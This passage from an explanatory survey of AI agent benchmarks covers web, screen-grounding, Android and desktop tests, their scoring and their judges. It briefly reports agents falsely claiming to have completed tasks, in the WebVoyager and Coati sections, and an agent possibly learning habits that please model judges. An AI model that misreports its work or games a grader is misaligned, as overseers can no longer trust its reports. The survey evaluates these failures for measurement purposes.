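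Part of the drop occurs because WebVoyager's tasks are easier. To test this, Xue and colleagues wrote a deliberately simple agent that searches Google, opens a result and checks whether the answer is there, without using the website any further. It solved 51% of a sample of 100 WebVoyager tasks but 22% of a sample from Online-Mind2Web, and only 3% of the hard ones. Their instructions for the main experiment also told agents not to use Google, which ruled out a shortcut that a real user might accept. Grading also explains part of the gap. WebVoyager's automatic judge reads the agent's final answer, and agents often reported success on tasks they had not completed.

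Wrong or missing filters and sorting accounted for 57.7% of Operator's failures, often because the agent had overlooked a price or date limit in the instruction. Operator also took 2.6 times as many steps as a person on the tasks it completed, and up to 44 minutes on difficult ones.

### WebJudge, and how far to trust it

Having people grade every run is slow, so Xue and colleagues also built an automatic judge, WebJudge. It works in three stages:

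1. A language model lists the requirements in the task. For a restaurant search, these might be the location and the minimum rating.
2. The model describes each screenshot from the run and rates its relevance from 1 to 5. WebJudge keeps those above a threshold, because a long run can produce more than 100 screenshots and the model would struggle with them all.
3. The model decides between success and failure from the task, the requirements, the selected screenshots and the list of actions. It does not see the agent's final answer.

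With OpenAI's o4-mini, WebJudge agreed with the human verdict on 85.7% of runs, compared with 78.7% for WebVoyager's method using the same model. The success rates it measured differed from the human ones by 3.8 percentage points on average.

The small gap in success rates partly reflects errors that cancel out. For Operator, WebJudge disagreed with people on 16.3% of tasks, yet its success rate was only 3 points lower (58.3% against 61.3%). If *FP* is the share of tasks it wrongly passed and *FN* the share it wrongly failed, then:

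$$FP + FN = 16.3 \qquad\quad FP - FN = 58.3 - 61.3 = -3.0$$

So *FP* is about 6.7% and *FN* about 9.7%, or 20 tasks wrongly passed and 29 wrongly failed. The totals are close only if the two kinds of error roughly balance, which they may not do for a different agent. With o4-mini, WebJudge's score for Claude Computer Use 3.7 was 9 points too low. With GPT-4o, its scores for all six agents were too high, Operator's by more than 10 points.

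WebJudge also relies on screenshots, so it can miss the same brief events that an agent misses between steps.

### Repeatable or realistic

Mind2Web uses saved pages that never change, so anyone can still run the 2023 test, and agents can't accidentally buy anything because the pages aren't live. Deng and colleagues acknowledged from the start that the test also fails agents for choosing valid alternatives.

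Live websites accept those alternatives, but they change. Almost half the original tasks had gone stale in about two years, and the live ones will too. Xue and colleagues promise to replace stale tasks with others of similar difficulty, so two scores from different months may rest on slightly different tasks, and on sites that have become easier or harder to use. Websites also block bots. Online-Mind2Web leaves out tasks on sites with strong bot protection, so it doesn't test agents against an obstacle they would meet in real use.

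Live tests also need a judge, because there is often no fixed right answer. The cheapest flight next Friday, for example, depends on the day of the test. Mind2Web-Live, an earlier adaptation, checked for particular web addresses or page elements along the way, but these checks break when a site changes. Other researchers have built working copies of websites that agents can explore freely and repeatedly, but the copies take so much effort to build that each benchmark has only a few.

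### Scores in 2026

Reported scores suggest that the benchmark is close to solved. In its March 2026 announcement of GPT-5.4, OpenAI reported a success rate of 92.8% using only screenshots, compared with 70.9% for the agent in its Atlas browser. The announcement does not identify the judge. Steel.dev's *Online-Mind2Web*, a table of reported scores last updated in April 2026, lists one higher score, 97.0% for the commercial version of Browser Use, whose developers graded it with a judge they had built themselves.

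| Agent | Score (%) | Grader |
|---|---:|---|
| Browser Use Cloud | 97.0 | Browser Use's own model judge |
| GPT-5.4 | 92.8 | Not named by OpenAI |
| Claude Opus 4.6 in Agent Browser Protocol | 90.5 | Not named, but all 300 results are public |
| Yutori Navigator | 78.7 | People |
| MolmoWeb 2, largest version | 75.3 | GPT-6 Luna |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 70.7 | GPT-6 Luna |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 65.8 | GPT-6 Luna |

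The bottom three rows, the newest, come from the release of MolmoWeb 2, a family of open web agents from the research institute Ai2. *Introducing MolmoWeb 2* (Wiggers, 2026) announced the release on December 2, and Le Fil IA's news summary, *MolmoWeb 2* (2026), gives the scores and names the judge. MolmoWeb 2 learned partly by attempting tasks on real websites while a model graded each attempt. It may have learned habits that score well with model judges in particular, so a score from human graders would be useful. The older gap between tests also remains, as the same agent scored 94.2% on WebVoyager.

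Claude Opus 4.6 appears twice in this table, with scores 25 points apart. The harness, the judge and perhaps the websites differed between the two runs, and the published figures don't show how much each contributed to the gap. Ranking the agents by score would therefore be a mistake.

The choice of judge can change how agents rank. Steel.dev lists results from Yutori, which makes Navigator and had several agents graded both by people and by WebJudge. Navigator scored 78.7% with human graders and 64.7% with WebJudge, a 14-point gap that is far larger than the 3.8-point average in the original paper. Claude 4.0 scored higher than Claude 4.5 with human graders (61.0% to 55.0%) but lower with WebJudge (47.7% to 59.3%).

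Independent testing has not kept up. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) tested a range of models with two standard harnesses, and GPT-5 with SeeAct scored highest, at 42.3%. Its maintainers have since paused adding new models. The OSU NLP Group at Ohio State University runs the official leaderboard, which lists human and automatic grades in separate tables. The group asks entrants to use WebJudge with o4-mini. Developers who want a human grade now pay for one. In one such service, Careerflow's *Submit Your Agent for Evaluation*, several reviewers grade each task and the company sends the result to the leaderboard.

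Agents have clearly improved a lot since 2025, when human graders gave the best one 61.3%. It is harder to tell whether the best agent now completes 80% or 95% of these tasks, because nobody has published how often the judges that gave the highest scores agree with people.

The name "Mind2Web" is also now ambiguous. Mind2Web 2, by Gou and colleagues (2025), is a separate set of 130 long research tasks that end in a written answer with citations. In September 2026, OpenAI reported on its *GPT-6 Astra* page that tasks finish 1.9 times as fast as with GPT-5.6 Sol "on the Mind2Web benchmark", without saying which version. It probably meant Online-Mind2Web, since it had used that test in March and completion time means little on saved pages where nothing runs. The speed figure combines the new model with a faster version of the Codex harness, so it does not show how much of the gain came from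 the model, and OpenAI gives no success rate.

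## ScreenSpot and ScreenSpot-Pro: finding the right place to click

SeeAct often planned the right step on a web page and then clicked the wrong element. ScreenSpot and its successors test the clicking alone. The model receives one screenshot and one instruction, such as "delete file or folder", and returns one point. The answer is correct if the point falls inside the box that a person drew around the target:

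$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\,[\,p_i \in B_i\,]$$

Here *p*ᵢ is the model's point for instruction *i* and *B*ᵢ is the target's box. The bracket equals 1 if the point is inside the box and 0 if it isn't. If a model returns a box instead of a point, the center of that box counts as its answer. This scoring rule is much stricter than the matching rule for taps in Android in the Wild.

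### ScreenSpot and its corrected version

*SeeClick* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) introduced ScreenSpot along with a model trained to find things on screens. Four graduate students took more than 600 screenshots while using phones, desktops and websites as they normally would. They drew boxes around elements that people often use and wrote 1,272 instructions, one for each element.

The SeeClick model scored highest, at 53.4%, and GPT-4V scored 16.2%. Icons and other controls without text were much harder to locate than text. On desktops, SeeClick found 72.2% of the text targets but only 30.0% of those without text. Most of its wrong clicks landed near the target, which suggests that it often recognized the right element but misjudged its exact position.

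The answer key also had errors. In *OS-ATLAS*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024) found misplaced boxes, near-duplicate questions, instructions for elements missing from the screenshot, and ambiguous questions with only one accepted answer. They changed 144 of the 1,272 questions, about 11%, and released the result as ScreenSpot-v2. SeeClick's score barely changed (55.1%), but newer models soon passed 90%, which left little room to tell them apart.

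### ScreenSpot-Pro

*ScreenSpot-Pro* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test built from professional software. It has 1,581 instructions, each with its own screenshot. It covers 23 applications, including Photoshop, AutoCAD, MATLAB and Excel, as well as ordinary tasks in Windows, macOS and Linux. People with at least five years' experience of a program recorded the examples, during their regular work where possible. They pressed a shortcut key to capture the screen, then immediately drew a box around the target and wrote the instruction. At least two annotators reviewed each example.

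ScreenSpot-Pro's screenshots show the whole screen, or both screens if the person taking them had two, whereas many in the original ScreenSpot are cropped. Most ScreenSpot-v2 images are smaller than 2,560 × 1,440 pixels, according to *GUI-Libra*, while those in ScreenSpot-Pro go up to 5,120 × 2,880. The average ScreenSpot-Pro target fills 0.07% of the image, compared with 2.01% in ScreenSpot, so a model that clicked at random would score about 0.07% on ScreenSpot-Pro.

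The best model in the first ScreenSpot-Pro tests, OS-Atlas-7B, scored 18.9%. It found 28.1% of text targets and 4.0% of icons. GPT-4o scored 0.8%, better than random clicking but too low to be useful in practice. Li and colleagues suggest that icons are harder partly because professional programs give them special meanings that rarely appear in the web pages used to train models. Scores also fell when the instructions were in Chinese, to 16.8% for OS-Atlas-7B and from 16.5% to 7.7% for another model, UGround.

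### What happens to a small icon

Take a toolbar icon 24 pixels wide on a 4K screen, which measures 3,840 × 2,160 pixels. That is at the hard end of the benchmark, since a square target of average area would be about 76 pixels wide on this screen. OS-Atlas-7B accepts at most 1,024 × 1,024 pixels, or about 1.05 million, while the screenshot has 8.3 million. To fit with its proportions unchanged, the image has to shrink by a factor of

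$$s = \sqrt{\frac{1024 \times 1024}{3840 \times 2160}} \approx 0.356$$

The model then receives an image of about 1,365 × 768 pixels, in which the icon is 24 × 0.356 ≈ 8.5 pixels wide. That may be too few pixels to distinguish it from the icon next to it. Aiming is also harder, because a click just over four pixels from the icon's center now misses. SeeClick's input is 448 × 448 pixels, which would leave the icon less than three pixels wide.

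The format of the answer can also cause misses. SeeClick gives each coordinate as a fraction of the screen with two decimal places. On a screen 3,840 pixels wide, neighboring answers are about 38 pixels apart, so an icon narrower than that can fall between two of them.

Cropping avoids the shrinking. Suppose the model makes a first guess from the small image, and the software then cuts a 1,024 × 1,024 region around that point from the original screenshot. The region fits the model's input at full size, so the icon is 24 pixels wide again, and only an eighth of the screen is left to search. The crop contains the icon only if the first guess lands within about 500 pixels of it, both horizontally and vertically.

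Li and colleagues tested this method with OS-Atlas-7B, and the score rose from 18.9% to 40.2% without more training. Crops of 512 pixels gave only 25.1%, probably because they cut out too much context and missed the target more often. In another version, GPT-4o suggested where to look based on how programs are usually laid out, and OS-Atlas-7B searched those areas. This version scored 48.1%, even though GPT-4o could hardly find any targets by itself. In the "delete file or folder" example, the simple method started too far from the target and settled on a file tab in a code editor behind the right window. The guided search found the open file window first and then the button in its toolbar.

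### Scores from 2025 to late 2026

Later models reached similar scores without this help. Xie, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Computer-Use Grounding via User Interface Decomposition and Synthesis*, reported 47.6% for Qwen2.5-VL-32B, an open model from Alibaba. *GUI-Spotlight* (2025) trained a much smaller model to narrow its focus in several rounds, which gave 52.8%. The figures for the newest models come mostly from the companies that make them, and the conditions differ:

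| Reported | Model | Score (%) | Tools |
|---|---|---:|---|
| December 2025 | GPT-5.1 | 64.2 | Python |
| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 72.7 | Not stated |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 86.3 | Python |
| September 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.9 | None |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 87.3 | None |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 92.7 | None |

The GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 figures are from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* (2025). With Python, a model can write code to crop and enlarge the screenshot, and OpenAI says scores are "much lower" without Python. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game* lists the Gemini score alongside the GPT figures but doesn't give its test conditions. The 2026 figures are all from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra page. The Claude score there is for Mythos, a version of Fable with fewer safeguards.

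GPT-5.6 Sol's 76.9% doesn't mean that it was worse than GPT-5.2, because GPT-5.2 had Python. GPT-6 Astra didn't have Python and still beat GPT-5.2 by more than six points, so the best models now find most small targets unaided.

At 92.7%, GPT-6 Astra still misses about 115 of the 1,581 targets. Some of those misses may be due to errors in the answer key, as in the original ScreenSpot. There is also no human score for comparison.

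### OSWorld-G: finer skills and impossible requests

Xie, Deng and colleagues, whose group overlaps with OSWorld's, object that screens as large as ScreenSpot-Pro's are rare in ordinary use. They have a point, and Li and colleagues also turned off display scaling, which makes buttons smaller than many people with such screens would see. But an agent that works in professional software may well encounter these layouts.

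The alternative from Xie and colleagues is OSWorld-G, a set of 564 examples at the ordinary resolutions of 720p and 1080p. They took the screenshots from earlier agents' attempts at OSWorld tasks and labeled each example with the skills it needs. An example can need several:

- Matching text (268 examples), such as selecting "As Attachment".
- Recognizing an element (337), for instance knowing that a floppy disk icon means "save".
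- Understanding the layout (252), such as closing the top notification when several have close buttons.
- Fine manipulation (154), such as placing the cursor between two characters.
- Refusing (54) when the target isn't there, as when the instruction is to open Firefox and the screen has no Firefox icon.

The best model, ByteDance's Seed1.5-VL, scored 62.9% overall but only 47.0% on fine manipulation. Models did worse at refusing instructions that had no target on the screen. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest refusal score, 38.9%, and eight of the 13 models never refused correctly. Xie and colleagues had trained their own models on more than 2.6 million examples of mismatched instructions and screenshots, but the larger one refused correctly in only 4 of the 54 cases. Neither ScreenSpot nor ScreenSpot-Pro tests refusal, since every instruction in them has a target. They therefore don't penalize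 a model that always clicks something, though in real software such a model might open the wrong program. These results are from 2025, and newer models may well do better.

Models miss some targets because they lack knowledge of the software. When Xie and colleagues rewrote every instruction to describe what the target looks like, scores generally rose. For example, "open the filter function" became a request to click the button with a funnel icon.

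Better grounding also helps agents complete whole tasks. GPT-4o completed 5.0% of OSWorld tasks when it chose its own coordinates, and 22.7% within 15 steps when it described each step in words and the larger grounding model did the clicking.

### What one click leaves out

Like other offline benchmarks, ScreenSpot and ScreenSpot-Pro don't require the model to detect a missed click and try again. They also don't test timing, because the button in a saved screenshot can't move or be covered by a dialog before the click arrives.

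Another limit is that a click can fall inside a volume slider's box without setting the volume the user asked for, such as 77.7%. *FineState-Bench* (Ji, Yang and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,209 tests of whether a model can choose an exact setting like this, covering 23 types of control on desktop, web and phone screens. The model gives one point to identify the control and another to set it. For a drag, only the point of release counts, so the model doesn't have to pick up the handle or follow a path.

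UGround had the highest average score for setting controls, 22.8%, and put its first point on the right control 53.0% of the time. On sliders, it found the control in 82.1% of cases but never the right spot. It did much better on steppers, the plus and minus buttons that change a number, finding the control in 96.7% of cases and the right spot in 80.0%. The models tested are old, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the gap between finding a control and setting it is more informative than the scores.

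FineState-Bench's main measure is called the "exact state" success rate, but the test uses still images, so no slider moves and the resulting state comes from human labels. In nearly every result, this measure equals the share of points that landed in the right region. Ji and colleagues infer that a model that hits the region usually reaches the exact state, but the two figures may match only because of how the data were labeled.

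The breakdown by control type is also suspicious, because every model in it scores 0% on seven types, including dropdowns and date pickers, even at finding them. UGround finds most switches and tabs, so its complete failure on dropdowns looks more like a fault in the data or scoring than a lack of skill.

Some controls can't be set correctly from a still image. *Learn from Move* (Lu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) introduces *LatentGUIWorld*, a set of six small interactive tasks that hide how the controls respond. In one task, the agent drags a shape into its outline, but the distance the shape travels for a given mouse movement changes from one attempt to the next, so two attempts can start with identical screens and need different movements. The agent has to move the shape a little, see how far it went and adjust.

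Lu and colleagues trained a model that receives a new image after every movement, button press and release. It succeeded in 50.0% of attempts across the six tasks, compared with 19.6% for a version that had to issue each click or drag as a single action. Further training by trial and error raised success on the dragging task from 41.3% to 92.0%. The tasks are artificial, and most real sliders behave more predictably. But the experiment measures whether an agent can correct its aim while it acts, which a one-click score does not.

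### The case for using the accessibility tree

Another argument is that agents shouldn't need to aim so often, because the accessibility tree already gives the positions of many controls. Tactile, the tree-first tool that raised Codex's success rate on Mac tasks by about nine points, can sometimes avoid aiming. Liu and colleagues designed it to call a button's "press" action, when the tree offers one, without using coordinates. Tactile then checks the program again, for example to see whether a checkbox is now selected.

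Claude Code's success rate also rose, from 33.3% to 43.8% on 96 tasks, but this is weaker evidence than the Codex result because the comparison favors Tactile. The higher figure takes the best result on each task from three settings, one of which is the agent without the tool. It therefore can't be lower than the original score, and chance would raise it somewhat across three attempts.

The main reply is that trees are often incomplete. Liu and colleagues accept this, and list drawing canvases, video timelines and remote desktops among the places where an agent still has to work by sight. The design and video programs in ScreenSpot-Pro have many such areas.

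A model that finds 92.7% of tiny targets has less need for the positions listed in the tree. But locating a button doesn't show whether it is enabled or whether pressing it worked. A new screenshot may show whether the press worked if the result is visible. If it isn't, the agent needs the tree or some other check.

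## AndroidWorld: tasks on a live phone

*ScreenSpot-Pro* checks only where a click lands. *AndroidWorld* (Rawles, Clinckemaillie and colleagues, 2024) gives agents whole tasks on a running phone, then checks the phone's files, databases and settings to see whether the agents succeeded. It comes from a Google team that overlaps with the one behind *Android in the Wild*.

### 116 tasks with changing details

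The phone is an emulated Pixel 6 running Android 13. The 116 tasks cover 20 apps, and the apps with the most tasks are a calendar (17), the system settings (15), a note-taking app called Markor (14) and a recipe app (13). Some apps come with Android, and the others are open-source, in fixed versions. Rawles and colleagues chose apps that need no login and keep their data on the device, so that the benchmark can reset everything. It also sets the clock to October 15, 2023, at 15:34 before each task.

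Each task is a template with blanks. One template asks the agent to create a calendar event with a given date, time, title, description and duration. The software fills the blanks with random parameters generated from a seed, a number researchers can reuse to get the same parameters again. The templates can produce millions of different tasks, and the scoring code has to work for all of them. The parameters also determine what is on the phone at the start. If the task is to delete certain events, the software adds those events to the calendar, along with others the agent should leave alone.

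In 91 of the tasks, the agent has to do something on the phone. In the other 25, it has to answer a question, such as how many runs the user logged this week, and its answer must match the expected one.

### One task from start to finish

One template reads: "Send a text message using Simple SMS Messenger to {number} with message: {message}". A run goes like this:

1. The software picks a random phone number and message and puts them into the instruction.
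2. It clears the phone's message database, so that an old message can't count as a success.
3. The agent operates the phone for up to 12 steps.
4. The software reads the database and looks for a message with the right number and text.
5. It clears the database again for the next task.

The software gets this access through the Android Debug Bridge (ADB), a developer tool for controlling a phone from a computer. An agent passes if it reaches the right result by any route. A database check also tends to keep working when an app's appearance changes. Some tasks, such as setting a timer without starting it, leave no convenient record, so for those the software reads the elements on the screen.

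A few tasks, such as turning on Wi-Fi and opening an app, have two parts and give half credit for completing only one. AndroidWorld's success rate is therefore not strictly the share of tasks completed. The best score in the paper, 30.6%, works out to 35.5 tasks.

In its published outline, the text message check looks only for the right message, so an agent that texted the wrong person first and then the right one would pass.

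### M3A and the first scores

At each step, AndroidWorld gives the agent a full-resolution screenshot and the accessibility tree. M3A, the agent that Rawles and colleagues built, can also use set-of-marks.

M3A calls a language model twice per step. In the first call, the model chooses an action and gives a reason for it. In the second, it compares the screen before and after the action and summarizes what M3A tried, whether it worked and what to do next. These summaries become the agent's history, which gives M3A a chance to detect mistakes at each step.

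| Agent | Model | Input | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---:|
| People | | Screen | 80.0 |
| M3A | GPT-4 Turbo | Tree | 30.6 |
| M3A | GPT-4 Turbo | Tree and marked screenshot | 25.4 |
| M3A | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Tree and marked screenshot | 22.8 |
| M3A, no guidelines or summaries | GPT-4 Turbo | Tree | 19.8 |
| M3A | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Tree | 19.4 |
| SeeAct, adapted for Android | GPT-4 Turbo | Tree and marked screenshot | 15.5 |

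The human score of 80% comes from two software engineers, who had one attempt at each task. Most of their errors were misreadings or small slips, such as typing the wrong file extension, so a higher score is possible.

AndroidWorld mostly avoids on-screen movement. Its harness can wait for the screen to settle before capturing it. Rawles and colleagues adapted a set of small web tasks for the phone, but left out one about chasing a moving circle because even people couldn't do it on an emulator. In one exception among the 116 tasks, the agent must write down the words that appear in successive frames of a video. An agent that gets one screenshot per step would probably have to pause or rewind the video to catch them all.

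### How much luck is in a score

Rawles and colleagues ran M3A with three seeds and got 27.6%, 26.3% and 33.2%. To find out why the scores varied, they ran each of five tasks 20 times with the same parameters and 20 times with different ones.

Results varied somewhat even with identical parameters, because the model didn't always give the same output, and varied much more when the parameters changed. With the fixed seed, M3A never successfully added an expense or edited a note, but with other seeds it did so fairly often. The expense app shows categories such as "Housing" immediately, while "Food" appears only after a sideways scroll that M3A never discovered. Replacing the text of a note was also harder than adding a line at the top.

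This matters when comparing agents. The three scores have a standard deviation of about 3.7 points. If two agents both vary that much and each runs once with its own seed, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{3.7^2 + 3.7^2} \approx 5.2$$

Two equally good agents would then differ by more than five points about a third of the time, and chance could plausibly explain gaps of up to about ten points. Averaging three runs for each agent cuts that range to about six. These figures are rough, since they rest on three scores from one agent, and giving both agents the same seeds would remove some of the variation. But better agents seem to vary about as much. In *Coati*, Ying, Shi and colleagues (2026) ran their phone agent three times on all 116 tasks and got 89.7%, 87.1% and 82.8%.

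### Close to saturated, with a good harness

Coati's average of 86.5% and the 82.6% that *HyMobileAgent* (2026) reports for another phone agent are both above the human score. Developers have claimed even higher scores, including 97.4% for an agent called FinalRun. At these levels, gains of a few points are hard to tell from luck, so the benchmark is close to saturated for the best agents.

Rawles and colleagues set each task's step limit at about twice the number of steps a person needs. In their task list, 63 of the 116 tasks allow 12 steps or fewer and only four allow more than 50, so a high score is mainly evidence of how well an agent does on short tasks.

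Scores depend heavily on the harness. In *AndroidFlux*, Lim, Jang and colleagues (2026) ran many agents themselves and measured 62.1% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash with a fairly simple harness. Coati uses the same model, and Ying and colleagues also ran rival agents on it. The strongest rival, Artemis, scored 77.6%, and FinalRun scored about 59%. Lim and colleagues measured 71.6% for FinalRun, but on the older Gemini 3 Flash, so neither result is a direct check of the 97.4%.

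The way the emulator runs may also affect scores. GUI-Owl-1.5-8B-Thinking, a model trained to operate interfaces, has a published score of 71.6%. Lim and colleagues measured 72.4% on an ordinary emulator but 54.3% in their customized container, a packaged copy of the test environment. This 18-point gap is much larger than different random seeds would normally produce. A ranking assembled from different papers is therefore weak evidence of which model is best.

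### What critics object to

Chen and colleagues, who built D-GARA to test agents with interruptions, call most of AndroidWorld's tasks "pure and simple" and note that nothing unexpected happens during them. The step limits also suggest that the tasks are simple. However, Rawles and colleagues noted in the original paper that open-source apps can be harder to use than popular ones because they are less polished and offer fewer shortcuts. Individual screens may be harder for this reason, but success on AndroidWorld doesn't transfer well to commercial phone use. HyMobileAgent scored only 42.0% on its developers' own test, which uses physical phones and Chinese apps.

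Another problem is that scoring requires privileged access to an app's internal data, which, as Sui and colleagues point out, commercial apps don't provide. Researchers can read the database of an open-source notes app on an emulator, but not the orders a shopping app stores on a company's servers. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) adds that AndroidWorld varies the details of the task without systematically varying the interface's appearance or the apps' starting data, and that no automatic check confirms that every random variant can be completed.

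Scoring by final state also means that an agent can pass without using the screen. *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026) tested agents that worked through typed commands. One of them, Claude Code with Opus 4.7, completed 71.8% of AndroidWorld's tasks, slightly more than the best screen-based agent that the paper reran. Typed commands are a legitimate way to get work done, but a score achieved with them is not evidence of skill with a GUI.

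*MobileWorld* (2025) introduced a harder live benchmark, with longer tasks that often span several apps. Some tasks also require the agent to ask the user a question or call external software tools. Scores on the GUI-only tasks are already high. *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) reports 82.1% for its 27-billion-parameter model with the standard limit of 50 steps, and 85.5% with a limit of 100 steps.

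### AndroidDaily: commercial apps without inside access

AndroidDaily, from May 2026, tests agents on the kind of apps AndroidWorld leaves out. It has 350 tasks in 94 closed-source apps for shopping, food delivery, travel, social media and other everyday uses. Agents operate real phones, with at most 60 steps and 40 minutes per task. The benchmark includes 226 tasks with at least three constraints, such as a price limit or a particular location.

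Sui and colleagues couldn't access the apps' internal data, so they wrote guidelines for judging each task from what appears on the screen. The guidelines cover what the agent must do, how good its output must be and what it must avoid, such as making a payment that the user only wanted to preview. GRADE, an evaluator that runs on a vision-language model, first goes through the screenshots one by one and records relevant facts, such as a price that appears on only one screen. It then checks those facts against the guidelines and decides whether the agent succeeded.

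GRADE agreed with carefully checked human verdicts on 87.4% of 879 attempts, but it is too lenient with weak agents. It passed 274 attempts, and 86 of those, nearly a third, were failures. Overall, it wrongly passed 12.9% of the failed attempts and wrongly failed 11.7% of the successful ones. If those rates held for every agent, one with a true success rate of *p* would score

$$0.883\,p + 0.129\,(1-p)$$

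An agent that actually completed 60% of the tasks would score about 58%, but one that completed 10% would score about 20%. The rates must vary somewhat between agents, because the lowest score in the paper, 9.7%, is below the score this formula predicts for an agent that completes no tasks.

The best agent, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 62.0%. Four models' success rates differ sharply from their AndroidWorld rates, which Lim and colleagues measured in their container.

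| Model | AndroidWorld (%) | AndroidDaily (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 49.1 | 62.0 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-32B-Thinking | 70.7 | 21.6 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B-Thinking | 54.3 | 19.0 |
| MAI-UI-8B | 51.7 | 9.7 |

Gemini's AndroidWorld score may be low partly because Lim and colleagues gave it a prompt written for another model. That can't explain why the other models, all specialized GUI models, did so badly on AndroidDaily. Sui and colleagues attribute much of the gap to how well models recover from problems. When a page loaded slowly or a pop-up appeared, general models such as Gemini more often went back or made a new plan, while specialized models tended to continue with the wrong approach or repeat themselves. The specialized models' training may also resemble AndroidWorld more closely than it resembles commercial apps.

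The stronger models had trouble when the app changed before they could act. Gemini 3 Flash took an average of 14.7 seconds per step. In one case, a model chose a cinema from a list, but before the tap arrived, an AI-generated answer appeared above the list and pushed the cinemas down, so the tap hit something else.

Each agent had only one attempt per task, and commercial apps keep changing, so AndroidDaily's scores are harder to reproduce than AndroidWorld's.

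### Living with mistakes

In one AndroidWorld run, M3A had to create a note with a particular name. It wrongly concluded that the name was already there, typed the note's text into the name field and never recovered. An offline test would have moved on to the next recorded screen despite the mistake, but on a live phone M3A had to continue from the screen its mistake had produced.

The final score still shows little about how an agent handles such errors. An agent that makes three mistakes and repairs them gets the same credit as one that makes none. An agent that notices its mistake but runs out of steps while fixing it gets no credit.

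Lim and colleagues built AndroidFlux to measure how well agents recover from mistakes. They took failed or clumsy AndroidWorld runs, found the first mistake, restored the phone to the moment just after it and let an agent continue from there. On the 80 tasks that people had checked, GUI-Owl-1.5-32B did better than Gemini 3.8 Flash from a clean start (56.3% against 51.3%) but much worse after a mistake (32.5% against 53.8%). The agents were usually dealing with another agent's mistake, though, which may be easier or harder to spot than their own.

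An agent may also report success on a task it has failed. Ying and colleagues gave Coati a component that checks each action's effect on the phone and looks for evidence before accepting that a task is complete. It reduced false claims of completion by about a third, while the success rate stayed about the same.

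## OSWorld: tasks on a real desktop

OSWorld tests agents on a desktop computer much as AndroidWorld tests them on a phone. When Xie and colleagues released the benchmark in April 2024, the best agent scored about 12% and people scored about 72%. By August 2026 an agent had scored 90%, but the tasks, step limits and scoring had changed by then.

### 369 tasks on Ubuntu

OSWorld's main set has 369 tasks on Ubuntu, a version of Linux. Thirty of them are impossible, usually because they require a feature that the program no longer has or never had.

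| Software | Tasks | Of these, impossible |
|---|---:|---:|
| Several programs together | 101 | 1 |
| LibreOffice Calc (spreadsheets) | 47 | 1 |
| LibreOffice Impress (slides) | 47 | 0 |
| Chrome | 46 | 3 |
| GIMP (image editing) | 26 | 10 |
| Ubuntu's own settings and tools | 24 | 5 |
| LibreOffice Writer (documents) | 23 | 1 |
| VS Code (programming) | 23 | 5 |
| VLC (video and music) | 17 | 3 |
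| Thunderbird (email) | 15 | 1 |
| Total | 369 | 30 |

Nine computer science students spent about 1,800 hours building the tasks. They drew on help forums, tutorials and how-to videos, invented many of the tasks that span several programs, and adapted 84 tasks from other benchmarks, including Mind2Web. Some instructions still read like forum posts. In one, a user has closed the slide "pannel" in Impress and asks how to get it back. Many tasks start partway through someone's work, with files already open.

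Xie and colleagues chose Linux for OSWorld, though only about 3% of desktop computers ran it in 2023. They did so because copyright restricts the use of Windows and macOS in a public benchmark, and because open-source programs are easier to set up and inspect. They also adapted 43 tasks for Windows.

Eight of the Ubuntu tasks use Google Drive and often fail to start properly, for instance because the computer's network address has changed. Xie and colleagues allow testers to leave these out, so many published scores cover 361 tasks. The version of OSWorld for Inspect, a testing framework from the UK government, supports only 246.

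### What agents see and do

Each attempt runs in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that the harness can reset to a saved state. The agent receives a 1,920 × 1,080 pixel screenshot, the accessibility tree, or both. It acts by writing Python code for pyautogui, a library that controls the mouse and keyboard. For example, `pyautogui.click(300, 540)` clicks at those coordinates. One action can contain several such lines, or a loop that repeats them. The agent can also reply WAIT, DONE, or, to declare the task impossible, FAIL.

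The agent's instructions include the computer's password, so it can install software and change system settings. It can also open a terminal, a window for typed commands. In one successful run in 2024, GPT-4V opened a terminal and extracted a video's subtitles with two commands.

OSWorld can record video of the screen, but Xie and colleagues did not give the recordings to the models because they judged that the models could not yet use them. The agents got no sound either. In *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025), XLANG Lab, the University of Hong Kong group behind the benchmark, explains that it had avoided adding many tasks that require understanding video or reacting in real time. Agents can do the VLC tasks, such as rotating a video or changing a keyboard shortcut, from still images.

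### One task from setup to check

In one task that Xie and colleagues describe, a user wants recent transactions added to a bookkeeping spreadsheet. A configuration file lists the steps the harness takes before and after the agent's attempt. The harness first downloads the spreadsheet and pictures of the receipts to the desktop, then opens the spreadsheet in LibreOffice Calc.

The agent has to open the receipts, work out what the user bought and for how much, and enter these details in the right cells. When it replies DONE or runs out of steps, the harness brings the spreadsheet window to the front. In some tasks the harness then also saves files, so an agent that did not save its work does not always fail.

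To check the result, a "getter" copies the finished spreadsheet out of the virtual machine and downloads a correct version that the researchers prepared. A comparison function then tests whether the two files closely match in specified ranges of cells, such as A1 to A8.

OSWorld has 134 evaluation functions because different programs keep their results in different places. If the task is to add recipients to an email without sending it, there is no sent message to inspect, so the check reads the addresses from the accessibility tree. If the right answer changes over time, as a paper's citation count does, a script looks up the current value. A task can also have several acceptable results, and one Writer task in the documentation has three.

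As in AndroidWorld, some tasks give partial credit, so the success rate is not strictly the share of tasks completed.

The checks mostly don't test for side effects. In one task, the agent must delete the cookies Amazon has stored. The simplified, published check looks only for Amazon's cookies, so an agent that deleted every cookie on the computer would pass. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that they found no efficient way to detect such damage.

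### The 2024 results

In the first experiments, agents had 30 minutes per task as well as the limit of 15 steps. These are the overall scores, in percent, for some of the models with each kind of input:

| Model | Tree only | Screenshot only | Both | Set-of-marks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4 | 12.24 | – | – | – |
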